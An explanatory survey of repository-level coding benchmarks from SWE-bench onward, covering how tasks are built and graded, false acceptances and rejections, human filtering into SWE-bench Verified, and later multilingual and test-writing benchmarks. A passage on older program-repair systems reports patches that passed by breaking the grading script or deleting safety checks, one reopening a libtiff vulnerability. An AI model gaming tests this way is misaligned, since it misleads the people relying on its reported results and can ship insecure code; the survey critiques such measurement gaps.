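# Repository-level software engineering benchmarks for language models, from SWE-bench onward, and what their pass rates hide

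## How a repository-level coding benchmark decides that a task is solved

A repository-level coding benchmark measures how well a language model can change real software. The model receives an entire project and a written request, then edits the code. A program runs tests on the result and records a pass or a fail. The model's score is the percentage of tasks it passes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and many later benchmarks grade the same way. People use the scores to rank products and also to assess risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) lists SWE-bench among the company's measures of how far a model can act on its own, which help it track catastrophic risk.

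### What a task consists of

The SWE-bench projects are hosted on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, and much of the vocabulary comes from there. In GitHub's glossary, a repository contains all of a project's files and each file's revision history. A commit is a saved change to one or more files, with its own identifier that lets anyone restore the project to its state at that point. An issue is a suggested improvement, a task or a question about the repository, very often a bug report. A pull request is a set of proposed changes, which the project's collaborators either reject or accept and merge into the code.

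In software testing, a unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. A regression test checks that something that already works still does, so it should keep passing whatever else changes.

A SWE-bench task is a merged pull request, taken apart. The pull request must have resolved an issue and must also have changed the project's tests. The text of the issue becomes the request. The repository stays frozen at the commit just before the pull request, so the model sees the code with the problem still in it. The pull request itself splits in two by file name. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path become hidden tests, and the remaining changes become the gold patch, the reference solution. (A patch is the set of code changes that a model or a person submits for a task.)

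The benchmark's builders sort the tests by running them twice, first without the gold patch and then with it. A test that fails without the patch and passes with it is a fail-to-pass test, which checks the change that the issue asked for. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which serves as a regression test. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. It has a 140-word issue, a codebase of nearly 400,000 lines, and a gold patch that changes about 15 lines.

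One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that a function called kernS crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" and includes the few lines of code that trigger the crash. The fail-to-pass test calls kernS on the same text and checks that it returns the right expression. OpenAI's annotators gave both the issue and the test their best rating.

SWE-bench also treats the request as complete at the start, and the model cannot ask what the writer meant. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes this fixed-specification approach as standard, and says that newer benchmarks with longer tasks have kept it.

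Programmers ask questions when a request is incomplete, and missing detail changes scores a good deal. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to remove detail from 500 SWE-bench requests, then let models question a simulated user who had the full text. Asking questions helped every model, but none did as well as it had with the full request. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of its full-request performance. The models seldom asked questions unless the prompt required it.

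*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 75 tasks from three benchmarks, using a simulated user who starts with a vague request and adds requirements one at a time. Under the same grading, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when given the full request and 26.7% with the simulated user, while GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Part of the drop is an artefact, because the simulated user sometimes never mentioned a necessary requirement. This problem accounted for about 12% of the labels that an AI reviewer gave to failures. Even so, carrying out a settled request and finding out what somebody wants seem to be rather different skills, and a fixed-specification score measures only the first.

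### The rule

The model works through a scaffold, a program that lets it search files, edit code and run commands. A separate program, the harness, does the grading afterwards. In SWE-bench, the harness restores the repository to its starting commit, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the test files. If the patch does not apply, the harness tries to fix its formatting, and if that fails too, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the harness looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test by name in the test log and counts any missing test as a failure.

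The rule itself is short. Let Fᵢ be the fail-to-pass tests of task i, and Pᵢ its pass-to-pass tests. The score of the task is

sᵢ = 1 if every test in Fᵢ and every test in Pᵢ passes, and sᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The pass rate, or resolve rate, is the mean over all N tasks:

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N.

There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the issue but breaks one of 51 older behaviours gets zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. Jimenez and colleagues named intermediate outcomes, such as "Breaking Resolved" for that first case and "Partially Resolved" for a patch that passes some of the fail-to-pass tests and breaks nothing, but these labels don't affect the score. The official protocol was still all-or-nothing when *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) applied it.

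Grading this way needs no human reviewer, every model faces the same tests, and anyone with the harness can repeat the result. A patch also doesn't have to resemble the gold patch, which matters because bugs often have more than one good fix. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' own, so a grader that compared text would have rejected them.

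### What came before

Earlier coding benchmarks used much smaller tasks. HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), has 164 hand-written problems. Each problem describes a single function, and an average of 7.7 unit tests check the model's code. There is no surrounding project to search or break. Even at this scale, HumanEval's tests missed a significant amount of wrong code, which the automatically generated inputs in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) exposed.

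The closer ancestor is automated program repair, which aims to build software that fixes bugs by itself. Many of its systems use generate-and-validate, which means they try many small edits and keep one that passes the project's tests. Researchers call an edit that passes these tests a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct.

GenProg, a prominent system of this type, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reran GenProg's 414 published patches and found that only 110 were plausible and only 5 were correct. Those 5 covered 2 of the 105 defects.

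The other 304 patches had passed because of faults in the test scripts and the harness. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and did not check its output. For the programming language PHP, the script that evaluated each patch was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could break the script, and the crash could count as a pass.

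The 110 plausible patches did pass their tests, but 104 of them were equivalent to deleting functionality. Typically, the test suite had a case where a safety check fired when it shouldn't and no case where it *should* fire, so deleting the check satisfied every test. One of these deletions reintroduced a libtiff vulnerability that let a remote attacker run arbitrary code. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

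They also repaired the harness, added tests that caught the bad patches, and reran GenProg. It found 13 new patches that passed the tests but were wrong. After they added tests for those as well, it found none.

These proportions do not carry over to language models, because GenProg could make only a narrow range of edits and searched for patches using the same tests that were later used to evaluate them, whereas SWE-bench hides its fail-to-pass tests. The explanation that Qi and colleagues gave still applies. Developers write tests for people who understand the program and want it to work. A thin test suite may be adequate for them, but it is much less reliable when it is the only check on whether a patch is correct. This was a familiar complaint in the field by 2016, when Long and Rinard noted in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* that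 most of the patches accepted by many then-current systems failed on cases outside the test suite.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

Dijkstra (1970) pointed out in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never rule them out. The SymPy function accepts any text, but the new test tries only one input, so a patch that handled that input and crashed on every similar one would pass. How strongly a pass indicates that the task is solved depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether their expected outcomes are right, and whether the harness ran them properly.

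The second of these is the oracle problem. An oracle is whatever determines the correct outcome, such as a test assertion, a reference solution or a person's judgement. In SWE-bench, it is a set of assertions that came with one particular solution.

A false acceptance happens when the grader passes a wrong patch, usually because low-coverage tests check too little of the request. If the grader fails a correct patch, that is a false rejection. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The writer of the issue points out that a function ignores its "copy" argument and asks whether they have missed something. The developers decided to retire the argument, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they chose while discussing the pull request. A model that made the argument work instead would fail.

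The request in that task never mentions a warning, so the prompt is underspecified, meaning that it omits behaviour the hidden tests check. The test is also overly strict, because it requires the warning's exact wording, an implementation detail that the request never stated.

Both kinds of error fit into one line of arithmetic. Let R be the pass rate, f the share of passing patches that are wrong, and m the share of failing patches that are right. Of all tasks, a fraction R pass, and 1 − f of those deserve to. A fraction 1 − R fail, and m of those deserved to pass. So

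true rate = R(1 − f) + (1 − R)m.

The pass rate R exceeds the true rate by Rf − (1 − R)m, where f is the fraction of accepted patches that are wrong and m is the fraction of rejected patches that are correct. The first term is the share of all tasks that are falsely accepted, and the second is the share that are falsely rejected. When the two terms are equal, the pass rate equals the true rate.

Take an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, with f at 20% and m at 30%:

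| Pass rate | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected | True rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 120 | 40% | 140 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 60% | 120 |
| 90% | 90 | 15 | 75% | 105 |

In the middle row, the reported pass rate is exactly right even though nearly a quarter of the individual verdicts are wrong, so comparing only the totals would not reveal the errors. In the other two rows, the same error shares make a weak model look weaker than it is and a strong model look stronger, because the number of patches subject to each kind of error depends on the pass rate.

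In practice, f (the share of passing patches that are wrong) and m (the share of failing patches that are correct) vary with the model as well as with the tests. Jimenez and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the unsuccessful patches that applied did not pass a single fail-to-pass test, so m was probably low for models like those. Two models with the same pass rate can also have different true rates. At a pass rate of 60%, a model with f at 5% and m at 10% has a true rate of 61%, while a model with f at 30% and m at 5% has a true rate of 44%.

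An error rate should also be reported with its denominator. The 60 wrong patches accepted in the middle row are 12% of all tasks, 20% of passing patches and 30% of wrong patches. Any of these percentages could be published as "the false acceptance rate", but only the 20% can be used as f in the formula.

An audit that inspects only passing patches can estimate f, the share of those patches that are wrong, but not m, the rate of false rejections. If R is 60% and f is 20%, the true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if every rejected patch was wrong, to 88%, if every one was correct. The upper end is implausible, but the range is too wide to treat the score minus false acceptances as the true rate.

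The formula also assumes that every patch is either right or wrong, and that someone can tell which. According to Wu and colleagues, a program-repair study by Le and colleagues had 35 professional developers judge 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on 118 of the patches. The formula does not account for contamination either, which is the presence of a task or its solution in a model's training data. It counts a correct fix as a true success even if the model recalled it from memory.

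Adding tests can reduce the number of wrong patches a benchmark accepts, but it cannot make the benchmark accept a correct patch that the old tests rejected. As Wu and colleagues point out, for a fixed set of patches, extra tests can only shrink the accepted set or leave it unchanged, because a patch that passes the larger suite has also passed the smaller one. If the test writers take the expected answers from the gold patch, including its quirks, the new tests will reject some correct patches that used to pass.

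## 2023 to 2024: SWE-bench and its human-filtered subset

SWE-bench took its tasks from work that programmers had already finished. This made the benchmark easy to build and extend, but the people who wrote the requests and tests had no benchmark in mind. Much of the work on SWE-bench in 2024 was an attempt to deal with the resulting problems.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues started from the 5,000 packages downloaded most in August 2023 from PyPI, the public index of Python software. They preferred popular projects because these tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors. They narrowed the list to the top 100, found each package's repository and checked that its licence allowed free use. The benchmark draws on 12 projects.

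The 12 projects had 93,139 pull requests in total. A script kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited a test file, which left 11,407 candidates. It identified issues by searching each pull request's title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". The test-file requirement excluded any fix merged without changes to the tests, however important.

Jimenez and colleagues next ran each candidate's tests twice, first without the gold patch and then with it. They discarded a candidate if any step failed, from installing the project to applying the patch, which removed about half of the candidates. They then used the test logs to discard every candidate in which no test had changed from fail to pass.

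They also discarded candidates whose first log contained an ImportError or an AttributeError, which Python raises when code refers to a name that does not exist. These errors often meant that the tests called a function introduced by the gold patch. Nobody could guess that function's name from the issue, so the task would have been close to impossible. This filter guarded against one type of overly strict test from the beginning, although OpenAI showed in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that at least one such task got past it.

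| Project | Pull requests | Candidates | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| sympy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| sphinx | 4,931 | 645 | 187 |
| matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| pytest | 5,147 | 750 | 119 |
| xarray | 3,416 | 812 | 110 |
| astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| pylint | 3,848 | 787 | 57 |
| requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 |
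| seaborn | 1,004 | 203 | 22 |
| flask | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| **Total** | **93,139** | **11,407** | **2,294** |

About 2.5% of the pull requests became tasks, and these tasks are far from an even sample of Python programming. The web framework Django supplies 37% of them, and Django and SymPy together supply more than half, so a model that was good at those two projects would score well on SWE-bench as a whole. Most of the tasks are bug fixes. Among the labels developers had attached to the issues, 442 mark bugs and 167 mark feature requests, though most labels record something else, such as the part of the project concerned.

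Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 40% have two or more. Jimenez and colleagues cited this as evidence of robust evaluation, but it also means that in the other 60%, only one test checks whether the model did what the issue asked. They did not claim that tests were enough, and warned that model-written code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than code written by people.

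### A two-line fix in Django

The task django__django-11451, numbered after its pull request, is about as simple as these tasks get. The issue to be resolved is a ticket on Django's issue tracker by Augustin (2019), *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*.

authenticate() takes a username and a password and looks for a matching user. A website can offer several ways to log in, each handled by its own piece of code, and Django tries them in turn. If somebody logs in by another method, authenticate() may receive no username and no password. The old code still searched the database for a user with no username, even though no such user can exist, and then ran the password hasher, which takes a lot of computation.

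Django hashes the password even when the username is unknown, so that an attacker can't work out from the response time which usernames exist. Augustin argued that skipping this step would not leak anything, because different login methods run different code and take different amounts of time anyway.

The ticket ends up proposing a solution, and the gold patch consists of the same two lines:

```python
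if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The missing lines go just before the database query. The ticket names the function and shows the code around the gap, so a model has little to do beyond finding the file and inserting the lines. The developers merged the fix two days after the report. GPT-5.2 could later produce the lines from the task's name and part of its title, without seeing the repository.

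One test in Django's test suite matches this change exactly and is very probably the task's hidden test. In Debian's copy of *test_auth_backends.py*, which comes from a later version of Django, the test calls authenticate() with no credentials, then with only a username, then with only a password. Each call must make no database queries and no calls to the hasher. The suite repeats the test for three types of user account.

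A model that followed only the ticket's title and checked for a missing username would fail the test, because a username without a password would still trigger a query. That seems fair, since the body of the ticket covers both cases. But a patch that returned early for an empty password as well as a missing one would pass, even though nobody had asked for that change and it could lock out an account whose password is blank.

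### The first scores

The average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines, far more than any model could read at once in 2023. Jimenez and colleagues used a retrieval program to choose some of the files. The model then had to write its patch in one attempt from those files and the issue, without searching the codebase or running anything.

The SWE-bench paper used two methods to choose which files to show the model. The first was BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, in this case the issue text. The model received the top-ranked files, up to a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the second method, called "oracle" retrieval, the model received the files that the gold patch had edited. This setting is unrealistic because programmers don't normally know in advance which files they will need to change, but it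 helps to separate finding the fault from fixing it.

With a 27,000-token context limit, BM25 found every file that the gold patch edited in about 40% of tasks, and none of them in almost half. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, solved 45 of the 2,294 tasks (1.96%) with BM25. It solved 4.8% when given the right files, and 5.9% when Jimenez and colleagues also cut those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side. Finding the right code was clearly a problem, but Claude 2 still failed about 94% of tasks when shown roughly where to make the edits.

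As the context limit rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, BM25 found more of the relevant files, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Models also struggled with the patch format. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied, and the harness had to repair nearly a third of those first. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17% of the tasks.

At a pass rate of 2%, false acceptances can inflate the score by at most two percentage points. It therefore made sense for the benchmark's maintainers in 2024 to worry mostly about tasks that no model could pass.

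### Letting the model work in the repository

The next large gain came from the scaffold. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave the model a set of commands for working in the repository. At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command, then sees the result before choosing the next command. It can run the project's existing tests or write a small program to reproduce the bug. When it stops, its changes become the patch.

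Yang and colleagues designed the commands around the models' weaknesses. If a search finds more than 50 results, SWE-agent prompts the model to narrow the query instead of listing them. The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. The edit command replaces a range of lines and checks the syntax. If the edit causes a syntax error, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model the error. To save space, SWE-agent shortens all but the last five command outputs to one line each.

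With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks (12.47%), up from 1.31% for the same model with retrieval. Claude 3 Opus solved 10.46% with SWE-agent, up from 3.79% with retrieval. With GPT-4 Turbo, each solved task cost an average of $1.59 using SWE-agent, compared with $0.13 using retrieval.

Yang and colleagues also tested a plain Linux command line on a subset of 300 tasks to see where the gain came from. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of these tasks with retrieval, 11.00% with the command line and 18.00% with SWE-agent. So slightly more than half of the improvement came from letting the model act in the repository, and the rest came from SWE-agent's special commands.

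Some designs that suit people did not suit the models. A search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many code editors do, lowered the score to 12.0%, below the 15.7% the model reached with no search tool. The model tended to page through every match until it used up its budget or context window. The smaller differences in these experiments call for some caution. On 300 tasks, the gap between 15.7% and 18.0% is seven tasks, and Yang and colleagues found that the tasks the agent solved could vary considerably between runs.

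SWE-agent made it clear that a SWE-bench score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI noted in August 2024 that GPT-4's reported scores on the 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% with CodeR. Two companies could therefore test equally good models and publish very different scores.

The benchmark's developers later added a "bash only" setting to deal with this. Every model gets the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with a command line and no special tools. Results from versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold may still not be comparable, because the two versions receive the model's commands differently. In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified with about 100 lines of Python, according to SWE-bench's news page. Perhaps stronger models had less need for elaborate interfaces.

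### A cheaper subset and a more reliable harness

The developers released the 300-task subset, SWE-bench Lite, in March 2024 because the full benchmark was expensive to run and discouragingly hard. According to SWE-bench, they kept only tasks with at least 40 words in the request and a gold patch that changed one existing file in no more than three places. They removed tasks whose requests contained images, outside links or references to other issues. They also removed tasks whose tests checked error messages, a common reason for tests being too strict. They sampled the 300 tasks from those that remained.

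SWE-bench Lite appears to be easier than the full benchmark, although it is described as preserving the same range of difficulty. Its rule allowing only one edited file removes many of the larger changes. Claude 2 scored 3.00% on Lite and 1.97% on the full set with the same retrieval method, and SWE-agent scored 18.00% and 12.47%. By August 2024, the best scores on the public leaderboards were 43% on Lite and 20% on the full benchmark, though different systems may have held them. OpenAI also thought the Lite selection had made the benchmark easier. Lite scores are therefore not interchangeable with full-benchmark scores, even from the same year.

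The other change in 2024 was to the software environments in which the tests ran. Jimenez and colleagues had built these by hand, one for each release of each project. One environment per task would have been more dependable but far more work. They recreated the environments with conda, which installs a chosen set of packages, and assumed that this would make results repeatable.

SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) acknowledges that the original setup left too much unspecified. In April 2024 the developers fixed the exact version of each package, but scores still varied with the operating system and each user's settings, so a correct patch could fail because of the computer it was tested on.

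In June 2024, SWE-bench's developers moved the harness to Docker, which runs each task in its own container. A container packages a program with the libraries and system files it needs, so it behaves in much the same way on any machine. In the new harness, the gold patches, which are the official solutions, passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks and on all 300 in Lite.

This check is useful, but it shows only that the environment works for one correct patch. Even in a container, a different correct patch can fail if the tests require something specific to the gold patch.

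At first, storing all the containers took about 2,000 gigabytes, although users could store less if they accepted slower runs. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, later shrank the collection to 67 gibibytes and ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 62 minutes on a single machine.

### How reviewers cut the benchmark to 500 tasks

OpenAI had helped build the container harness because it wanted to use SWE-bench in its own risk assessments. Its staff had noticed that some tasks looked hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. If so, the benchmark understated what models could do, which could lead OpenAI to underestimate their risks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench developers set out to find the faulty tasks by having people read them.

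OpenAI worked with 93 software developers who knew Python to review a random sample of 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, and applicants had to pass a test based on these. The reviewers did not need to know the 12 projects beforehand, but they had time to get familiar with each codebase.

Three people reviewed every task separately. They rated two possible faults:

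- Is the issue so underspecified that it would be unfair to test a model on it?
- Do the fail-to-pass tests reject valid solutions?

The ratings ran from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. Reviewers also estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write the solution, and they could describe any other serious problem in a free-text box.

OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings on each question, so one reviewer could remove a task that the other two thought was fine. Under this rule, reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample after including other problems.

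At most 68.3% of the tasks had either fault, so at least 31.1% had both. This means at least four-fifths of the tasks with an underspecified issue also had unfair tests. Such an overlap would be expected if both faults often come from the same mismatch between the issue and the tests, as in the scikit-learn task with the unmentioned warning.

The true share of faulty tasks in SWE-bench is probably lower than the 68.3% that the filter removed. If each of the three reviewers wrongly flagged one sound task in ten, independently of the others, a sound task would have a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing all three, and the filter would discard the other 27% of sound tasks. OpenAI said that the filter was probably overzealous, and preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

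About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI included as many as possible of the tasks that reviewers expected to take over an hour, filled the remaining places at random, and released the resulting 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024.

Even with that preference, few long tasks remained. Reviewers had estimated that 22.2% of the sample, or about 377 tasks, would take more than an hour, but Verified has only 45 of these. If OpenAI took every long task that survived the review, as its account suggests, then about 12% of the long tasks survived, compared with roughly 37% of the shorter ones. Perhaps larger changes involve more decisions that aren't specified in the issue. Reviewers thought that 196 of the 500 tasks in Verified would take less than 15 minutes to fix, and a high score on it is mostly evidence about small repairs.

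### What the review did to the scores, and what it missed

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, using a scaffold called Agentless. The score could have risen because OpenAI removed impossible tasks or because it removed hard but solvable ones.

OpenAI tested whether scores were higher on Verified only because it had a larger share of easy tasks. It compared scores within each band of estimated difficulty, which should have stayed the same if that were the only reason, as they roughly did on Lite. On Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. This is good evidence that many of the discarded tasks were unfair. It isn't conclusive, because a band such as "under 15 minutes" is wide and the discarded tasks could have been the harder ones in it.

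The same figures give a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o passed the discarded tasks. If it solved about 33% of the 31.7% that survived, those successes account for 10.5 of its 16 percentage points on the full benchmark. The other 5.5 points must come from the discarded tasks, so it solved around 8% of them. That is much less than 33%, but some of these tasks were evidently solvable, or at least passable.

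Both of the review's rated questions were about tasks that reject correct work. The larger gap in the review is that nobody had to check whether a wrong patch could pass. Reviewers could mention this in the free-text box, and OpenAI gives tests that are easy to game as an example of something to report there. In the formula for the true rate, the review was designed to reduce m, the share of failing patches that are right, and did little about f, the share of passing patches that are wrong.

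For example, the new test for the SymPy task with the kernS function tries only one input. The reviewer gave it the top rating because it would cover all possible solutions. That correctly answers the question reviewers were asked, since any proper fix would pass. But a patch written only for that input would also pass, and the rating has no way to show this.

The word "verified" overstates what the review established. SWE-bench describes the reviewers as having ensured that the test patches are correct. They checked that the tests were fair to good solutions, but did not check that the tests catch bad ones. Most wrong patches that passed the original tests would still pass them.

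The omission was understandable in August 2024. The benchmark had a known fault that made models look worse than they were, the best system solved a fifth of the full set, and checking whether a test is fair is easier than imagining every wrong program that might pass it. The omission mattered more as scores rose. If 10% of passing patches are wrong, they add 3.3 percentage points to a score of 33.2%, but 8.1 to a score of 80.9%.

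### Verified becomes the standard figure

OpenAI intended Verified to replace both the original benchmark and Lite, and it largely did within months. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted the entries on the public leaderboards. By mid-November 2024, Verified had caught up with Lite at 41 entries each. By 18 September 2025, Verified had 133 entries, while Lite had 79 and had gained none since June.

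Companies submitted 74 of the 133 entries on Verified, and purely academic groups submitted 42. The highest Verified score at that point was 76.8%, from a large publicly traded company, and the median was 46.6%. The highest score on Lite was 60.3%.

Researchers built SWE-bench to be too hard for the models of 2023. According to OpenAI, scores on its Verified subset later became standard in announcements of leading models. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies use coding benchmark scores to promote their models, and that other companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy.

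The best reported score rose from 74.9% in the summer of 2025 to 80.9% in February 2026, a gain of six percentage points, or 30 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%, which would be 25 to 50 tasks. The latest gains were about as large as the estimated number of faulty tasks, so it was no longer clear whether a new record came from better programming or from guessing more accurately what the tests required.

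OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores that February, after an audit of the tasks its models kept failing. SWE-bench's website still has a leaderboard for Verified. But when the AI company Cognition launched a coding model in July 2026, the results table in Pan, Baronio and colleagues' *SWE-1.7* (2026) listed three other benchmarks, including a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but not Verified.

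## 2024 to 2026: more languages and other kinds of work

SWE-bench Verified measures repairs to a dozen Python projects. From 2024 on, researchers applied the same method to other programming languages, and then to work other than resolving reported issues. Benchmarks in other languages checked solutions in largely the same way, using tests from each project's developers. Other kinds of work usually required a new way to check solutions, and some of these new checks cover much more than SWE-bench's tests do.

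### Leaving Python

Much of the work of extending a benchmark to a new language is getting old software to run, because each language has its own tools for installing projects and running tests. An early Java version of SWE-bench had only 91 tasks, and Rashid, Bock and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-PolyBench* that about 85% of them concerned Jackson, a library for reading and writing structured data.

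*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) tests models on JavaScript, the main language of web pages. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, several of whom had also built SWE-bench and SWE-agent, chose 17 projects that display visual content such as maps, charts and diagrams. They kept only tasks with an image or video in the issue or the tests, which left 1,478 candidates out of 135,000 pull requests. Setting up the software took about ten hours of manual work per project, and they could still install and test only 679 of the candidates. They ran each of these ten times and removed 36 because their tests gave inconsistent results. They then read the remaining tasks and removed 24 as impossible, leaving 619. SWE-bench now lists 480 tasks for the benchmark.

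In 69 of the 619 tasks, the tests include a new type of check that renders the web page and compares a screenshot with the expected one, pixel by pixel. This can catch a misplaced label that an ordinary unit test would miss. Depending on the comparison's tolerance, it could also reject a sound fix that renders the page slightly differently.

The best initial score on SWE-bench Multimodal was 12.2%, from SWE-agent, when the best score on SWE-bench Lite was 43%. The images were probably part of the difficulty, since annotators judged them necessary in 83.5% of the 557 tasks that had images in the issue. But hiding the images from SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its score only from 16% to 13% on the 102 development tasks, which suggests that the model gained little from them. The tasks were also longer, with annotators expecting 44% to take a developer over an hour, compared with 9%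 in SWE-bench Verified.

The scaffolds were another problem. High scores on SWE-bench had come partly from scaffolds designed for it, and several of the best worked only on Python. Agentless finds the code to change by parsing it, and it solved none of the development tasks until Yang and colleagues spent 15 hours writing a JavaScript parser for it. They gave up on adapting two other scaffolds because each needed an almost complete redesign.

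Rashid and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division released SWE-PolyBench in April 2025. It has 2,110 tasks from 21 projects: 1,017 in JavaScript, 729 in TypeScript (JavaScript with type declarations), 199 in Python and 165 in Java. They left out every project that SWE-bench uses and configured the containers by hand. They also discarded pull requests whose tests load a file that the gold patch creates, because a model could write correct code and still fail by giving the file another name. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from later in 2025, handles this problem by giving the model the names that the tests use, according to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026).

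The best system on SWE-PolyBench, the scaffold Aider with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 14.1% of the tasks. Its score was 24.1% in Python, 15.8% in Java, 13.0% in TypeScript and 12.6% in JavaScript. Patch size also varies by language. The gold patches edit an average of 3.6 files in Java and 2.0 in Python, and Aider's score fell from 17.7% on one-file tasks to 7.9% on tasks with five or more files. But size doesn't explain all the differences between languages, since Aider did worse in TypeScript than in Java even though the TypeScript patches change far fewer functions and classes.

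All of these scores are probably somewhat lower than the model could achieve, because Rashid and colleagues had to switch off a step in which Aider normally runs a project's existing tests before submitting a patch. Keeping that step would have required the right test command and a log reader for every task.

Also in April 2025, Zan, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced *Multi-SWE-bench*, which had 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. Sixty-eight expert annotators vetted the tasks. The published version adds 500 Python tasks, the same number as in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 2,132.

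SWE-bench Multilingual, introduced with *SWE-smith* (2025), is the smallest of these benchmarks and has become the most widely used. It has 300 tasks in nine languages, none of them Python. Kabir Khandpur built it with the SWE-bench team and kept it small so that it would be quick to run. About 30% of the projects considered were dropped because they would not build or were too slow. Working alone, Khandpur also read the issues and rejected any that were vague, along with tasks whose tests would fail a valid solution, for instance by checking for a particular error message. OpenAI's reviewers did roughly the same for Verified.

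SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of the Multilingual tasks, compared with 63% on Verified. It did best in Rust (58%) and Java (53%) and worst in Go (31%) and C and C++ (29%). Each group has only 42 to 44 tasks, so a single project can change its score. In Go, for example, the model solved only 2 of the 14 tasks from Caddy, a web server, and would have scored 39% without them.

The gap may since have closed. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a page that tracks scores, lists 96.6% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, averaged over five trials. That leaves only about ten tasks unsolved, so tests that reject correct patches can lower the score by at most 3.4 percentage points. Nearly all of the possible error in the score would now come from wrong patches that pass.

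The highest score on LLM Stats' *Multi-SWE-Bench* leaderboard is 52.7%, from MiniMax M2.7. The leaderboard covers only six models, and the top three are all from MiniMax, so other current models may score higher.

### Writing the test instead of the fix

SWE-bench checks the model's patch with the developers' tests. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the model the same issue and repository but asks it to write tests that reproduce the problem, then uses the developers' patch to check those tests.

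The harness runs the model's tests on the original code and then again with the gold patch applied. The model succeeds if

- at least one of its tests fails on the original code and passes with the gold patch, and
- none of its tests fails with the gold patch.

A test that fails both before and after the developers' fix is broken or requires something the developers didn't do, while one that passes both times is harmless but unrelated to the bug.

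Any repair task with a gold patch can become a test-writing task in this way, so the benchmark needed no new data. Mündler and colleagues kept 1,983 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks and dropped the other 311 because the gold patch caused errors in their setup or did not reliably pass the developers' own tests. They ran most of their experiments on a Lite version with 276 tasks.

They also measured how much of the fix the tests exercise. The change coverage of a set of tests is

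ΔC = (changed lines that the new tests run) / (changed lines that any test can run),

where the changed lines include both those the gold patch removes and those it adds. A line counts as covered only if the new tests run it in addition to whatever the old suite did.

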